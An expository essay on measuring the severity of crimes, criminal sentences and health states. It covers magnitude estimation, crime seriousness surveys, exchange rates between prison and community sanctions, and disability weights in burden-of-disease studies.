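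Countries may also differ in how readily people use large numbers. Stevens thought such differences between individuals might be noise that averaging over a group would remove, but Pease and colleagues knew of no evidence that this works between countries. They recalculated each score as a distance from the country's median, in units of the country's average deviation. The fatal assault then scored between 5.2 and 5.5 in Taiwan, Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico, and between 7.9 and 9.3 in the United States, Canada and England. These scores are easier to compare, but comparing them requires assuming that typical seriousness and spread are the same in every country, and they no longer show how many times worse one harm is than another. Pease and colleagues thought plain rankings would be the least contentious choice.

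### The National Survey of Crime Severity

The largest study of this kind began in July 1977, when interviewers added severity questions to the US government's regular survey of crime victims. Over six months, 60,000 adults took part. The interviewers told them that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness score of 10, and asked them to give 20 to a crime twice as serious and 40 to one four times as serious. Each person rated 25 crimes from one of 12 forms, which covered 204 items in total.

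The researchers used the bicycle theft only as a modulus and left it out of the analysis. They again made stealing one dollar the unit of the published scores. The published list contains no one-dollar theft, though, and the cheapest thefts on it are of $10, so the unit seems to come from a curve fitted to larger thefts. These are some of the scores:

| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building, 20 people killed | 72.1 |
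| Bomb in a public building, one person killed | 43.9 |
| Factory knowingly pollutes a city's water, 20 people die | 39.1 |
| Bomb in a public building, nobody injured | 24.5 |
| Factory knowingly pollutes a city's water, one person dies | 19.9 |
| Theft of $10,000 from outside a building | 10.9 |
| Theft of $1,000 from outside a building | 6.9 |
| Theft of $100 from outside a building | 3.6 |
| Theft of $10 from outside a building | 1.7 |
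| Truancy by someone under 16 | 0.2 |

The four thefts illustrate the power law. From $10 to $10,000, the loss grows by a factor of 1,000 and the score by a factor of 6.4, which gives an exponent of about 0.27. At that exponent, doubling the amount stolen multiplies the score by about 1.2, and the amount has to grow about 13 times for the score to double.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics interpreted the scores as true ratios, meaning that the public considers a crime that scores 20 twice as serious as one that scores 10. This is a strong claim about 60,000 people who mostly rated different sets of crimes.

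### How much worse is twice the sentence?

Prison terms make a better test than most harms because they have a physical quantity that can be measured, time. In one experiment, psychologists used magnitude estimation and cross-modality matching to scale the seriousness of 22 crimes and the severity of the punishments for them. Judged severity grew roughly as the square root of the prison term's length (an exponent of about 0.5).

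Doubling a sentence therefore makes it only 1.41 times as severe, and a sentence must be four times as long to be twice as severe. If one year has a severity of 1, four years have a severity of 2 and ten years about 3.2. A second year adds 0.41, while an eleventh adds only 0.15. If it makes sense to add severity across people, two people who each serve one year would bear more in total than one person who serves two.

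The judged seriousness of the crimes also grew as the square root of the prison term. A crime judged twice as serious as another tended to carry a sentence about four times as long, which people judged twice as severe. The researchers concluded that the punishment usually fits the crime when both are measured by people's judgments.

This proportion between crimes and punishments is more reliable than the exponent. If people shrink large ratios when they turn them into numbers, they probably do so for both crimes and punishments, so the proportion still holds. The exponent can depend on the task, so a legislature couldn't safely base its sentences on the answers from one task alone. Stevens and Hilda Greenbaum found that exponents can be more than twice as large when people adjust a stimulus to fit a number as when they give numbers to stimuli. If the exponent for prison doubled, it would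 be about 1, and people asked to set a sentence twice as severe as one year would choose two years instead of four.

### Why category ratings give a different scale

People who rate the same items both in categories and by magnitude estimation usually produce two scales that don't match. Plotting one against the other gives a curve instead of a straight line, because the magnitude estimates climb steeply where the category ratings flatten out. In a simplified example, four penalties might get these values:

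| Penalty | Category rating | Magnitude estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Week-long curfew | 1 | 10 |
| Month-long curfew | 2 | 20 |
| Month of home confinement | 3 | 40 |
| Month in jail | 4 | 80 |

The step from home confinement to jail is as large as the step between the two curfews in the category ratings, but four times as large in the magnitude estimates, so the two scales can't both have equal intervals.

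Stevens argued that the category ratings are biased because people can tell small magnitudes apart more finely than large ones. An extra week makes an obvious difference to a one-week curfew but hardly any to a year-long one, so people use too many of their categories for mild items. He also reported that scales based on how often people confuse items, such as Thurstone's, are roughly proportional to the logarithm of magnitude estimates. He said this is expected if confusion grows in proportion to magnitude.

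His critics accepted the curve but not his explanation. They suggested that the four penalties may feel equally spaced, and that people who have to answer in multiples express equal steps as 10, 20, 40 and 80. Both explanations fit the table perfectly, because taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences. The choice matters to a court or a health service because it determines whether preventing the gravest harms should get far more weight than the category ratings imply.

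### The other items on the list

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range–frequency theory to explain why an item's rating depends on what else is on the list. According to the theory, people try to make each category cover an equal part of the range from the mildest item to the gravest, but they also try to use every category equally often. The judgement, J, is a compromise:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

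R is the item's position in the range, from 0 to 1. F is the share of the other items that are milder, and w is usually about 0.5.

Suppose a curfew is 40% of the way from the mildest penalty on a list to the gravest, so R is 0.4. If the list has many trivial penalties, the curfew might be worse than 80% of the others, which makes J 0.6 and the rating 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If many of the penalties are grave instead, it might be worse than only 10% of the others. J is then 0.25 and the rating falls to 2.0, even though the curfew and the ends of the list are the same.

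Comparisons like these also affect how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, people's judgements of the seriousness of their own illegal software downloading depended on how much they thought they downloaded compared with other people, not on the amount itself. On average, they believed that 84% of people downloaded more than they did.

A defender of Stevens can reply that magnitude estimation suffers less from this problem, because people can always give a larger number instead of running out of categories, and a modulus gives everyone the same starting point. These features help, but the national survey had both and still produced some odd results. A bomb that slightly injured one person scored 33.0, while one that slightly injured 20 people scored 30.5. Beating someone with fists scored 7.3 if the victim needed no medical treatment, 6.2 if they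 needed a doctor and 6.9 if they needed hospital care.

About 5,000 people answered each form, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggested that people who rated the bomb with 20 injuries may never have seen the version with one injury. This is plausible, so anyone comparing two scores should check whether the same people rated both items. Putting the most important comparisons on the same form would have avoided the problem.

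### Do people judge ratios or differences?

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, argued that people compare two items by subtracting one impression from the other, even when the instructions ask for a ratio.

Judgments of ratios and differences can be told apart because they can rank the same pairs of penalties differently. Suppose a curfew, home confinement, a short jail term and a long jail term have severities of 1, 3, 6 and 10. Home confinement is 3 times as severe as the curfew, while the long jail term is only about 1.7 times as severe as the short one. But the difference in severity is only 2 for the first pair, compared with 4 for the jail terms. Someone who follows both instructions should therefore reverse the order of the two pairs when the question changes from "how many times worse?" to "how much worse?"

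For most sensations, however, people put the pairs in the same order under both instructions. Ellermeier and Faulhammer cite such results for loudness and heaviness, and conclude that people seem to use one operation for both questions. The order alone can't show whether that operation is subtraction or division, because logarithms turn one into the other. But if people use only one operation, asking them for ratios doesn't guarantee that their answers are ratios.

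Supporters of direct estimation have two replies. The first is that the evidence for a single operation might come from faulty analysis. Stanley Rule and Dwight Curtis simulated answers produced by two different operations and tried to show how a researcher could mistake them for the product of one. Birnbaum (1980) reports Clairice Veit's response that her method diagnosed the simulated answers correctly and that they didn't resemble her real data.

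The other, stronger reply is that people sometimes do use both operations. Birnbaum and two colleagues found this in 1989 when people judged distances between places on a mental map. Distance has an obvious zero, since a place is no distance from itself, but it isn't clear what zero loudness or zero severity feels like. This suggests asking people to compare gaps in severity. For example, a researcher could ask how many times bigger the gap between jail and a curfew is than the gap between home confinement and a curfew. That is probably easier to answer than how many times worse jail is than a curfew, because the gap between a penalty and itself is zero, which gives people a natural starting point. The answers would still support only an interval scale.

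### Do seriousness scores add up?

Sellin and Wolfgang wanted to score a complicated crime by adding the scores of its parts, such as an injury and a theft. In 1974, Pease and colleagues tested a simple case of this by asking whether committing the same offence twice within a short time is twice as serious as committing it once. Only 32% of respondents said it was.

In the national survey's scores, the number of points added by a larger loss also depends on the rest of the crime. Raising the amount stolen from $10 to $1,000 adds 5.2 points to the score for a theft from outside a building. The same increase adds only 0.3 points for a robbery at gunpoint in which nobody is hurt, and 3.1 for one in which the victim is wounded and needs hospital care.

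Deaths are an even clearer case. A bomb that injures nobody scores 24.5 and a bomb that kills one person scores 43.9, so the death adds 19.4. If every death added as much, a bomb that killed 20 people would score 412.5, but it actually scores 72.1. Adding the published scores would make two bombings that each kill one person (87.8 in total) worse than one bombing that kills 20, which few people would accept if asked directly.

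Stevens's defenders can repeat his answer that measurement doesn't require addition. Two equal tones together have twice the intensity of one but, with an exponent of 0.3, sound only about 1.2 times as loud, and this may not be a flaw in the loudness scale. This is a fair defence of magnitude estimation. Pease and colleagues themselves accept that people may be able to judge both simple and complex offences consistently, as long as they judge each one directly.

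Even with this reply, the judgements don't justify adding scores, which is how the index turns a year's crimes into one number. Someone could still decide that every death should count equally, whatever respondents said about a bomb that kills 20. The weights for deaths would then come from a moral principle, and the survey would supply only the comparison between one death and other kinds of harm.

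### Testing what "twice" and "three times" mean

For decades the argument about ratios lacked a direct test. As *What are we estimating* recounts, mathematical psychologists repeatedly complained that neither the power law nor Stevens's method followed from simple conditions that anyone could check. In 1996 Louis Narens, a mathematical psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, supplied such conditions. Two of them matter most, and Augustin (2010), in *Extensions of Narens' theory of ratio magnitude estimation*, describes both as generally accepted to be crucial for interpreting people's answers:

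- Commutativity requires that the order of two adjustments makes no difference. Making a tone twice as loud and then three times as loud as that should lead to the same tone as tripling first and doubling afterwards.
- Multiplicativity requires that the numbers multiply as they do in arithmetic. Doubling and then tripling should lead to the same tone as a single instruction to make the first tone six times as loud.

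Ellermeier and Faulhammer tested both conditions on themselves and eight students. Each participant heard a tone through headphones and adjusted a second tone until it seemed two, three, five, six or seven times as loud. They also doubled the tones they had tripled and tripled the tones they had doubled. Everyone made each type of adjustment 15 times, from a quieter and a louder starting tone.

Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests. One participant, who doubled and tripled the loudness of a 40-decibel tone, reached 86.5 decibels in one order and 86.9 in the other. Multiplicativity failed in 16 of the 17 tests that had passed commutativity. The same participant stopped at 81.9 decibels when trying to make the tone six times as loud in one step. Among the seven participants whose results could be averaged, doubling and tripling produced a tone about 5 decibels louder than "six times" did, and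 also louder than "seven times" did.

Multiplicativity still failed when two participants repeated the test with an extra step, in which they first matched the starting tone and then made the result six times as loud. This step was added because making two adjustments can add more error than making one. The failures were also large enough to hear, since 5 decibels is about five times the smallest difference that a listener notices. A parallel experiment by Matthias Peißner on the brightness of circles on a screen had similar results, with commutativity holding for 8 of 11 people and multiplicativity failing for 9 of the 10 he considered.

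When only commutativity holds, Narens's theory still allows a ratio scale, but the numbers in the instructions can't be taken literally. If t is the starting tone, x the tone that someone produces when asked for "p times as loud", and φ the scale of loudness, then

φ(x) = f(p) × φ(t)

where f converts the number in the instruction into the ratio that the person actually produces. Suppose that f(2) is 3, f(3) is 5 and f(6) is 9. Doubling and tripling multiply the loudness by 15 in either order, but "six times" multiplies it only by 9. The person is using each number consistently, as a label for a fixed ratio, but the labels don't obey the rules of multiplication.

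This partly supports Stevens, because people's adjustments have a regular structure, and researchers could in principle measure f and correct for it. But changing an exponent wouldn't be enough. If f were a power function, f(2) × f(3) would equal f(6), and multiplicativity would hold. It doesn't hold for these tones, so Stevens's method can't be defended here by saying that people merely raise all their ratios to the same power.

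Commutativity also doesn't settle Birnbaum's question, because addition is commutative too. If "twice" means adding one fixed step and "three times" means adding a larger one, the result is the same in either order. Narens (2006) returned to this problem as Torgerson's conjecture, the idea that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli, whether they are asked to report a ratio or a difference.

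These experiments used tones and lights, and judgements of harm may behave differently. Narens thought that his conditions also applied to ordinary magnitude estimation, but Ellermeier and Faulhammer found it hard to see how they could when people judge one item at a time with no reference item. The simplest test for severity would use a penalty that respondents can adjust, such as the length of home confinement. Respondents would set a term twice as severe as one month, and then a term three times as severe as that. On other occasions they would triple the severity first and then double it, or directly set a term six times as severe as one month. Suppose the two orders led to the same term, but the direct setting was shorter. Then if a respondent called home confinement three times as severe as a curfew, and jail twice as severe as home confinement, we could not conclude that jail is six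 times as severe as the curfew.

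## How have restrictions on liberty been ranked and scaled?

In the early 1990s, judges in New Jersey could choose from several new sentences meant to fall between prison and ordinary probation. A judge who wanted to replace six months in prison with close supervision in the community had no agreed way to decide how long the supervision should last. A commission of the state's court system asked Robert Harlow, John Darley and Paul Robinson whether public opinion could be used to set equivalent sentences, and they reported their answer in *The Severity of Intermediate Penal Sanctions*.

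### Thirty-two sentences in New Jersey

Informal questioning had suggested that most people knew little about the newer sentences, so the 44 participants first read a description of each of the six types:

- Probation meant seeing a probation officer, on average twice a month, and sometimes drug tests or community service.
- Intensive supervision meant about 30 contacts a month, a full-time job, phone taps, searches at any time and a curfew that could start at 6 p.m.
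- Home detention meant staying at home at all hours, except with permission for approved reasons such as work.
- A weekend sentence meant a jail cell from Friday evening to Sunday evening, usually for many weekends in a row.
- Imprisonment meant sharing a cell of about 6 by 8 feet.
- Fines ranged from $1,000 to $25,000.

The participants then judged 32 sentences of different lengths and amounts, in a random order. Each person chose a number for a $15,000 fine and gave the other sentences numbers in proportion to it. They judged all the sentences again by drawing lines. In a practice task with lines of known length, people had slightly compressed large ratios when they drew lines, but hardly at all when they gave numbers. The researchers corrected for this and combined the two sets of answers into one score per sentence, so that only the ratios between scores have meaning.

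| Sentence | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 40 | 54 | 63 | 63 | 85 |
| Weekend sentence | 75 | 105 | 125 | 143 | 187 |
| Intensive supervision | 85 | 112 | 143 | 146 | 174 |
| Home detention | 86 | 131 | – | 187 | – |
| Imprisonment | 138 | 196 | 245 | 313 | 441 |

Eighteen months of intensive supervision was rated about as severe as six months in prison. Two years of home detention and three years of weekend detention scored close to a year in prison, and three years of intensive supervision was a little further off. A $25,000 fine scored 207, slightly above a year in prison. No alternative to prison, including the largest fine, scored as high as two years in prison. Five years in prison scored 641.

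A rough check using the weekend sentences, which are served in the same cells as imprisonment, shows that participants were not simply counting days in a cell. Three years of weekends add up to about 312 days and scored nearly as high as a year in prison. Six months of weekends add up to 52 days, but scored the same as 30 days of continuous imprisonment (75) and well below 60 days (114).

The equivalences are much less precise than they look from the scores. The 95% confidence interval for six months in prison runs from 75 to 201, and the one for 18 months of intensive supervision from 89 to 197. The researchers treated two sentences as different if the score of one fell outside the interval of the other. By this rule, six months of weekends was significantly milder than six months in prison, but only because its score of 74.84 was 0.01 below the start of the prison interval. Six months of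 intensive supervision scored ten points higher than weekends and counted as no different from six months in prison. Overlapping intervals show that the study couldn't distinguish two sentences, not that they are equally severe. Since the same people judged every sentence, comparing each person's answers for the two sentences would have been a better test.

The sample was also small and unusual. Eleven participants came from a grand jury pool, and the other 33 worked for a university or small businesses in the area. The researchers dropped six people who had left out the reference value or had apparently not judged in ratios, which left 38. The average correlation between two people's rankings was only 0.49, even though many of the comparisons were easy, such as five years in prison against six months of probation.

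The descriptions may have influenced the results too. The prison description mentioned free medical and dental care and told participants that prisoners could "relax all day if they wish". The description of intensive supervision began by saying it was for offenders who might otherwise go to jail, which hinted at how severe it was supposed to be. Describing a sentence is still better than letting participants guess what it involves, but testing a second version with different wording would have shown how much the descriptions affected the results.

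These scores describe punishments, and applying them to other restrictions would be risky. A quarantine order can keep someone at home as strictly as home detention does, without a conviction or the threat of jail. But New Jersey's home detention let people go out to work, which a quarantine usually doesn't. It isn't clear which difference matters more. A locked psychiatric ward or a secure children's home raises the same problem, because its purpose is treatment or protection. To place such restrictions on the same scale, researchers would have to include them in the comparisons.

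### Severity depends on type and length together

The New Jersey scores can't be reduced to a single weight for each type of sentence, such as "a month of probation is a quarter as severe as a month in prison", because prison's severity relative to other sentences generally changed with length. Prison was 3.4 times as severe as probation at six months but 5.2 times at three years. Compared with intensive supervision, it went from 1.6 to 2.5 times as severe. Only home detention kept a fairly steady ratio to prison, which was between 1.4 and 1.7 times as severe at all five lengths the two had in common.

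A power curve fitted to the eight prison scores has an exponent of about 0.5, the same as in the earlier experiment on crimes and prison terms. But the curve puts the score for one year in prison about a fifth too high and the score for five years about a fifth too low. From six months upwards, the scores are closer to a straight line that starts at 82 for zero months and rises by about 9 points a month. On this reading, going to prison at all is as bad as spending roughly nine extra months there, perhaps because even a short term can make someone lose a job or a home.

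The choice between a straight line and a square-root curve matters for long sentences. On the straight line, unlike the curve, each extra year adds the same severity, and combining two short terms into one long one lowers the total only because the person goes through the start once. Data from 38 people aren't enough to show which is right. Either way, a scale for sentences needs at least two numbers per type, one for the start and one for each further month. For intensive supervision, these would be roughly 68 and 3.

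Petersilia and Deschenes (1994), in *What Punishes?*, found a similar pattern among prisoners in Minnesota with a simpler method. They gave 48 men who had recently entered prison 15 cards, each naming a criminal sentence, and asked them to order the cards from least to most severe. The men also did a magnitude estimation task, but the researchers preferred the rankings because they doubted that everyone could do the arithmetic that ratios require. The researchers then used a statistical model to convert the rankings into an interval scale, with one year of intensive supervision set at 0.

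| Sentence | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | −1.80 | −0.15 | 1.45 |
| Intensive supervision | 0 | 1.25 | 2.49 |
| Prison | 1.56 | 4.17 | 7.38 |

Four more years of prison added 5.8 points, compared with 2.5 for four more years of intensive supervision. Part of this difference may reflect the men's strong agreement that five years in prison belonged at the top, rather than its severity, because a scale built from rankings places items further apart when people agree more about their order. Three years of intensive supervision again scored close to one year in prison. It is reassuring that prisoners in one state and residents of another reached roughly the same match by different methods.

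Whether prison is worse than probation depends on how long each lasts. The criminologist Ben Crouch asked 1,027 men convicted of felonies in Texas to choose between a prison term and a probation term in each of 11 pairs. *Offenders, Judges, and Officers Rate the Relative Severity of Alternative Sanctions* (May, Moore and Wood, 2008) reports that between 25% and 66% chose prison in five of the pairs. Petersilia and Deschenes summarise the same study as showing that most inmates preferred prison, which leaves out how much the choice depended on the lengths offered.

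Ratings of single restrictions can also understate how hard several are together. The men in Minnesota also rated how hard it would be to comply with 13 common conditions of probation, such as a weekly drug test or a 10 p.m. curfew. The average rating was 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant "relatively easy" and a 75% chance of success. In interviews, however, the men said that conditions that were easy one at a time became much harder together, especially over a long period. If success with one condition has no bearing on the others, someone with a 75% chance of meeting each of five conditions has only a 24% chance of meeting all five. The real chance is probably higher, because a person who meets one condition is more likely to meet the next, but it is still lower than for any single condition.

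Jacoby and Ratledge (1982), in *Measuring the Severity of Criminal Penalties*, designed a study to test whether the severities of combined penalties add up. Prosecutors rated 157 sentences from 0 to 10, including single penalties and pairs, such as a $100 fine with a treatment programme lasting from 30 days to a year. Varying one part while holding the other fixed is a good way to look for interactions. But the scale stops at 10, so if two penalties each score 6, their combination can't score 12 even if it is twice as severe as either one. A finding that combinations score less than the sum of their parts could therefore result from the scale. Magnitude estimation avoids this problem because it has no upper limit, and Sebba and Nathan (1984), in *Further Explorations in the Scaling of Penalties*, used it to test additivity too.

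Jacoby and Ratledge wanted to give courts sets of equally severe penalties to choose from, but they noted that suspending a driving licence doesn't punish someone who doesn't have one. The same is true to a lesser degree of most restrictions. A curfew is much harsher for a night-shift worker than for someone who rarely goes out, so two sentences that are equally severe on average may be very unequal for a particular defendant.

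### Exchange rates

Researchers can ask people what trades they would accept instead of asking for numbers in proportion to severity. Wood and Grasmick (1999), in *Toward the Development of Punishment Equivalencies*, described an alternative sentence to 415 prisoners in Oklahoma and asked how much of it they would endure to avoid four months in a medium-security prison, then eight months, then twelve. Each answer is called an exchange rate. A prisoner who would accept at most three months of the alternative to avoid four months in prison considers the alternative worse, month for month, while one who would accept up to ten months considers it milder.

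This method has an advantage over magnitude estimation because respondents only have to find the point at which two sentences are equally bad, not judge how many times worse one is than the other. This avoids doubts about what people mean by "twice". The rate is also in months, which a court can use. Asking about three prison terms instead of one lets researchers check whether the rate changes with the length of the term, as the New Jersey scores suggest it would.

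In Kentucky, May and his colleagues compared the answers of about 600 people on probation or parole, about 200 of the officers who supervised them, and 72 judges. These are the average numbers of months that each group would serve to avoid 12 months in prison:

| Alternative | Offenders | Judges | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| County jail | 5.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Boot camp | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Day fines (linked to daily income) | 12.2 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
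| Electronic monitoring | 14.0 | 16.3 | 17.6 |
| Halfway house | 14.4 | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Intermittent incarceration | 14.6 | 17.6 | 16.9 |
| Day reporting (regular visits to a centre) | 17.0 | 32.8 | 22.6 |
| Probation | 23.6 | 39.6 | 44.2 |

All three groups considered boot camp about twice as bad as prison, month for month. They also considered county jail worse than prison, although jail usually holds people for shorter terms. The men in Minnesota had ranked a year in jail and a year in prison about equally, and several said that prison time was easier because there was more to do and conditions were better.

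The question about community service asked for hours. Offenders would do 1,817 hours on average, judges 1,440 and officers 701. To rank community service against the other sentences, May and colleagues converted hours to months by assuming 20 hours a week, though they acknowledge that few offenders work that much. At that rate, the officers' answer comes to less than nine months, which makes community service harsher than prison. At 10 hours a week, it comes to 17.5 months, which makes community service milder. The officers' ranking therefore depends on the weekly hours that May and colleagues assumed.

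Ordinary averages are misleading for exchange rates, as they are for other ratios. If one person would accept 6 months of probation to avoid 12 months in prison, and another would accept 48, the ordinary average is 27 months but the geometric mean is 17. The Kentucky figures are ordinary averages of widely scattered answers. The officers' answers for day fines had a mean of 13.5 months and a standard deviation of 18.8, so a few very long answers probably raised the average considerably.

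The most serious problem is that exchange rates mix severity with risk. An offender who breaks the rules of a community sentence can still end up in prison after serving part of it. The prisoners in Oklahoma gave this as a reason for avoiding alternatives, along with the fear of abusive or hostile staff. Suppose someone thinks a month of probation is a quarter as bad as a month in prison. With no risk of failure, they should accept up to 48 months of probation to avoid 12 months in prison. If they expect a one-in-two chance of breaking a rule near the end and having to serve the 12 months after all, that risk is as bad as six months in prison, so they should accept only 24 months of probation. The exchange rate has halved, even though they think probation itself is no worse.

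This is close to the gap in Kentucky, where officers would accept 44 months of probation and offenders 24. A plausible level of fear of failure could therefore explain that gap, though the match doesn't prove that it does. Such fear also helps to explain why some people in *The Lesser of Two Evils?*, by Williams, May and Wood, would choose prison over a community sentence of any length, and perhaps why about a third of the offenders given a real choice in Oregon chose prison. An exchange rate of zero months more likely means that people expect to serve the year in prison whatever they choose than that they consider even one day of probation worse. Researchers who want to measure severity alone could tell respondents to assume that they will complete the alternative without being sent to prison.

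### Does living under a restriction change its place?

Offenders in Kentucky accepted less of almost every alternative than judges did. The survey asked the judges what they personally would accept, so this difference doesn't show that they underestimate the severity of sentences they have never served. A judge who went to prison would probably lose a career and a reputation, and might have more to fear from the other prisoners. A year in prison could therefore be worse for a judge than for someone who has already served time, and both groups may be right about themselves. To find out whether judges misunderstand offenders, researchers would have to ask judges to predict offenders' answers.

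May and his colleagues suggest that people with more direct experience of the justice system give lower exchange rates. The officers' answers fit this only partly. They were closer than the judges' answers to the offenders' for day reporting and halfway houses, but the judges' answer was closer for probation, which officers see every working day.

Comparing offenders with each other is more informative, because their circumstances are more alike. Across several of Wood's studies, people who had been in prison before were more willing to choose it than people who had not. An earlier survey of 152 arrestees found that those with more experience of the justice system rated prison as less serious relative to other penalties. One explanation is that people find prison more bearable than they had imagined. This would fit the evidence that people overestimate how long they will suffer from a loss.

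Other explanations are that people with prison records may already have failed on probation and expect to fail again, or that they may have fewer ties outside to lose. In Minnesota, inmates who were married or had children ranked prison and jail as more severe than single men did, while single men gave more weight to fines. Petersilia and Deschenes found no difference between men who had and had not been in prison before, but only about 16 of their 48 participants had been, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

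The best way to separate learning from selection is to question the same people before and after they serve a sentence. Petersilia and Deschenes describe a study that comes close to this, in which Apospori and Alpert (1993) found that arrestees raised their estimates of severity as the threat of punishment became real. This goes against the idea that contact with the system simply makes punishment seem milder, although facing a sentence is different from having served one.

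Sebba and Nathan asked 15 police officers, 15 prisoners, 26 probation officers and 28 criminology students to score 36 penalties by magnitude estimation. The prisoners gave the highest scores, followed by the students, the probation officers and the police. So prisoners regarded penalties as more severe than the other groups did, or at least used larger numbers. These results are compatible with Wood's findings, although they also seem to point the other way, because the two methods measure different things. A prisoner may consider every penalty harsher than a police officer does and still think prison is less bad relative to the alternatives than the officer does. And with only 15 prisoners and 15 police officers, a few people who tended to use large numbers could have shifted their group's average.

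Groups agree more on the order of penalties than on how much harsher one penalty is than another. In Minnesota, inmates and corrections staff ranked most sentences similarly, according to RAND's *Perceptions of punishment* (1995). In Kentucky, offenders and judges produced almost the same ranking, even though judges would serve nearly twice as much probation or day reporting as offenders would to avoid prison. Jacoby and Ratledge describe an earlier comparison of two groups of students who also agreed on the order of penalties but gave them quite different weights. A court can therefore rely on onlookers more safely to decide which of two sentences is harsher than to convert six months of prison into months of supervision.

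Even among offenders, a single conversion table would be more accurate for some than for others. In Oklahoma, women considered the alternatives to prison less punitive than men did and were more willing to participate. In the studies that May and his colleagues review, Black offenders were more willing than white offenders to choose prison over an alternative. If some of them expect worse treatment from supervising officers, a table based on average ratings would underestimate how severe supervision is for them.

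Who rates the sentences also affects research on whether courts have become harsher. Studies that count only months in prison treat every other sentence as zero. To avoid this, Pina-Sánchez, Gosling and colleagues built a Thurstone scale of sentence severity with the help of 21 magistrates and used it to examine whether sentencing guidelines had made sentences in England and Wales more severe. Magistrates are a reasonable choice for a study of what courts intend. But if they share the Kentucky judges' view of probation, a move from short prison terms to long periods of supervision would appear more lenient on their scale than on one based on offenders' ratings.

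## How is a severity scale given a fixed zero and unit?

The Minnesota scale of criminal sentences has its zero at one year of intensive supervision, though any other sentence would have worked as well. The choice doesn't matter if a court only compares sentences with each other. But a health ministry can't spend the same money on both asthma and preventing fatal accidents, so it needs to know how bad asthma is compared with having no illness and with dying.

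Choices between illnesses don't determine a severity scale's zero or unit. Fixing both requires two anchors, which are points with agreed values, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Health researchers set full health at 0 and death at 1, and an illness's disability weight is its position between them.

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, multiplies these weights by numbers of people. If 100,000 people live for a year with an illness that has a weight of 0.2, they lose 20,000 years of healthy life. The study adds the years people lose by dying early and reports the total in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Doubling a weight doubles the loss from living with that illness, so the ratios between weights have to be right, not just their order.

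### From choices to disability weights

In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) estimated weights for 220 health states. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. For each question, respondents read brief descriptions of two people's symptoms and limitations, with no disease named, and chose the healthier person. The household surveys used only states that could plausibly last a lifetime, so that respondents wouldn't confuse severity with duration. The researchers then used a probit model of Thurstone's type to turn the choices into values.

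One version of the web survey also asked about pairs of health programmes. The first programme had saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, and the second had saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong but non-fatal illness. Respondents chose the programme with the greater overall health benefit. Someone who finds the two equally good when the second prevents 5,000 cases gives the non-fatal illness a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

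This arithmetic assumes that everyone involved would otherwise have lived equally long, and that harm to 5,000 people is five times as bad as the same harm to 1,000. The second assumption is doubtful, because in the American crime survey a bomb that killed 20 people scored less than twice as high as a bomb that killed one. If 5,000 cases feel like only three times as many as 1,000, people will need more cases to balance the deaths, and the weight will be too low.

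The web survey asked these questions about only 30 states. Researchers use those answers to work out how fitted values correspond to weights, and then convert the values of all the other states. A straight line would be the simplest conversion, but it can produce weights below 0 or above 1. The GBD method avoids this by fitting a straight line to the log-odds, or logit, of the weight w:

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + bs

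Here s is the fitted value, and the anchor questions determine a and b. Suppose these give a weight of 0.05 for a fitted value of 0 and a weight of 0.50 for a fitted value of 2. The logits of these weights are −2.94 and 0, so a fitted value of 1 has a logit of −1.47, or a weight of about 0.19.

| Fitted value | Weight, logit conversion | Weight, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | −0.175 |
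| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.725 |

The illness at 1 is 3.7 times as severe as the illness at 0 under the logit conversion, but 5.5 times as severe under the straight-line conversion. Both conversions fit the paired comparisons equally well because they start from the same fitted values. Only more anchor questions about illnesses in the middle of the scale could show which conversion is more accurate.

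Anchor questions help less at the mild end of the scale. Preventing 10,000 cases of an illness equals preventing 1,000 deaths if the illness has a weight of 0.1, so people who put the weight at 0.05 or at 0.005 should all choose the life-saving programme every time. In the GBD study, 58 of the 220 states have weights below 0.05, and the shape of the curve largely determines how many times worse one of these states is than another.

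### Trading people, years and risks

The GBD's earlier weights came from a much smaller group, the ten health experts who evaluated 483 states for the 1996 revision (*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*). They relied partly on the person trade-off, in which people judge how many people with one outcome balance a given number with another. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of comparing longer lives for healthy people with longer lives for people who have a disabling condition. In that comparison, an expert could give the condition a weight above 0 only by treating disabled people's lives as less worth extending. The newer programme questions are also a person trade-off, but they avoid this problem because they are about preventing the illness.

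The two main alternatives ask people about their own lives:

- In a time trade-off, people choose between living with an illness and living for a shorter time in full health. Someone who is indifferent between ten years with chronic pain and seven years without it gives the pain a weight of 0.3.
- In a standard gamble, people choose between living with the illness and taking a treatment that will either cure them or kill them. Someone who would only just accept the treatment at a 90% chance of a cure gives the pain a weight of 0.1.

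The same person could give both answers without being confused. Giving up three years is a certain loss, while the treatment might kill them tomorrow, and someone who dislikes that risk will demand a high chance of success. Turner and colleagues report that people are consistently not risk-neutral when gambling with years of life, and that this may explain part of the gap between the two methods. The time trade-off assumes that someone who would give up three years out of ten would also give up six out of twenty. Person trade-offs don't involve personal risk, but the answers depend on views about fairness, such as a belief that saving lives always comes first.

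People may also consider some conditions worse than death. Quality-adjusted life years, a related measure that sets full health at 1 and death at 0, can give such conditions negative values. Disability weights stop at 1, their value for death, so they can't record how much worse than death someone thinks a condition is.

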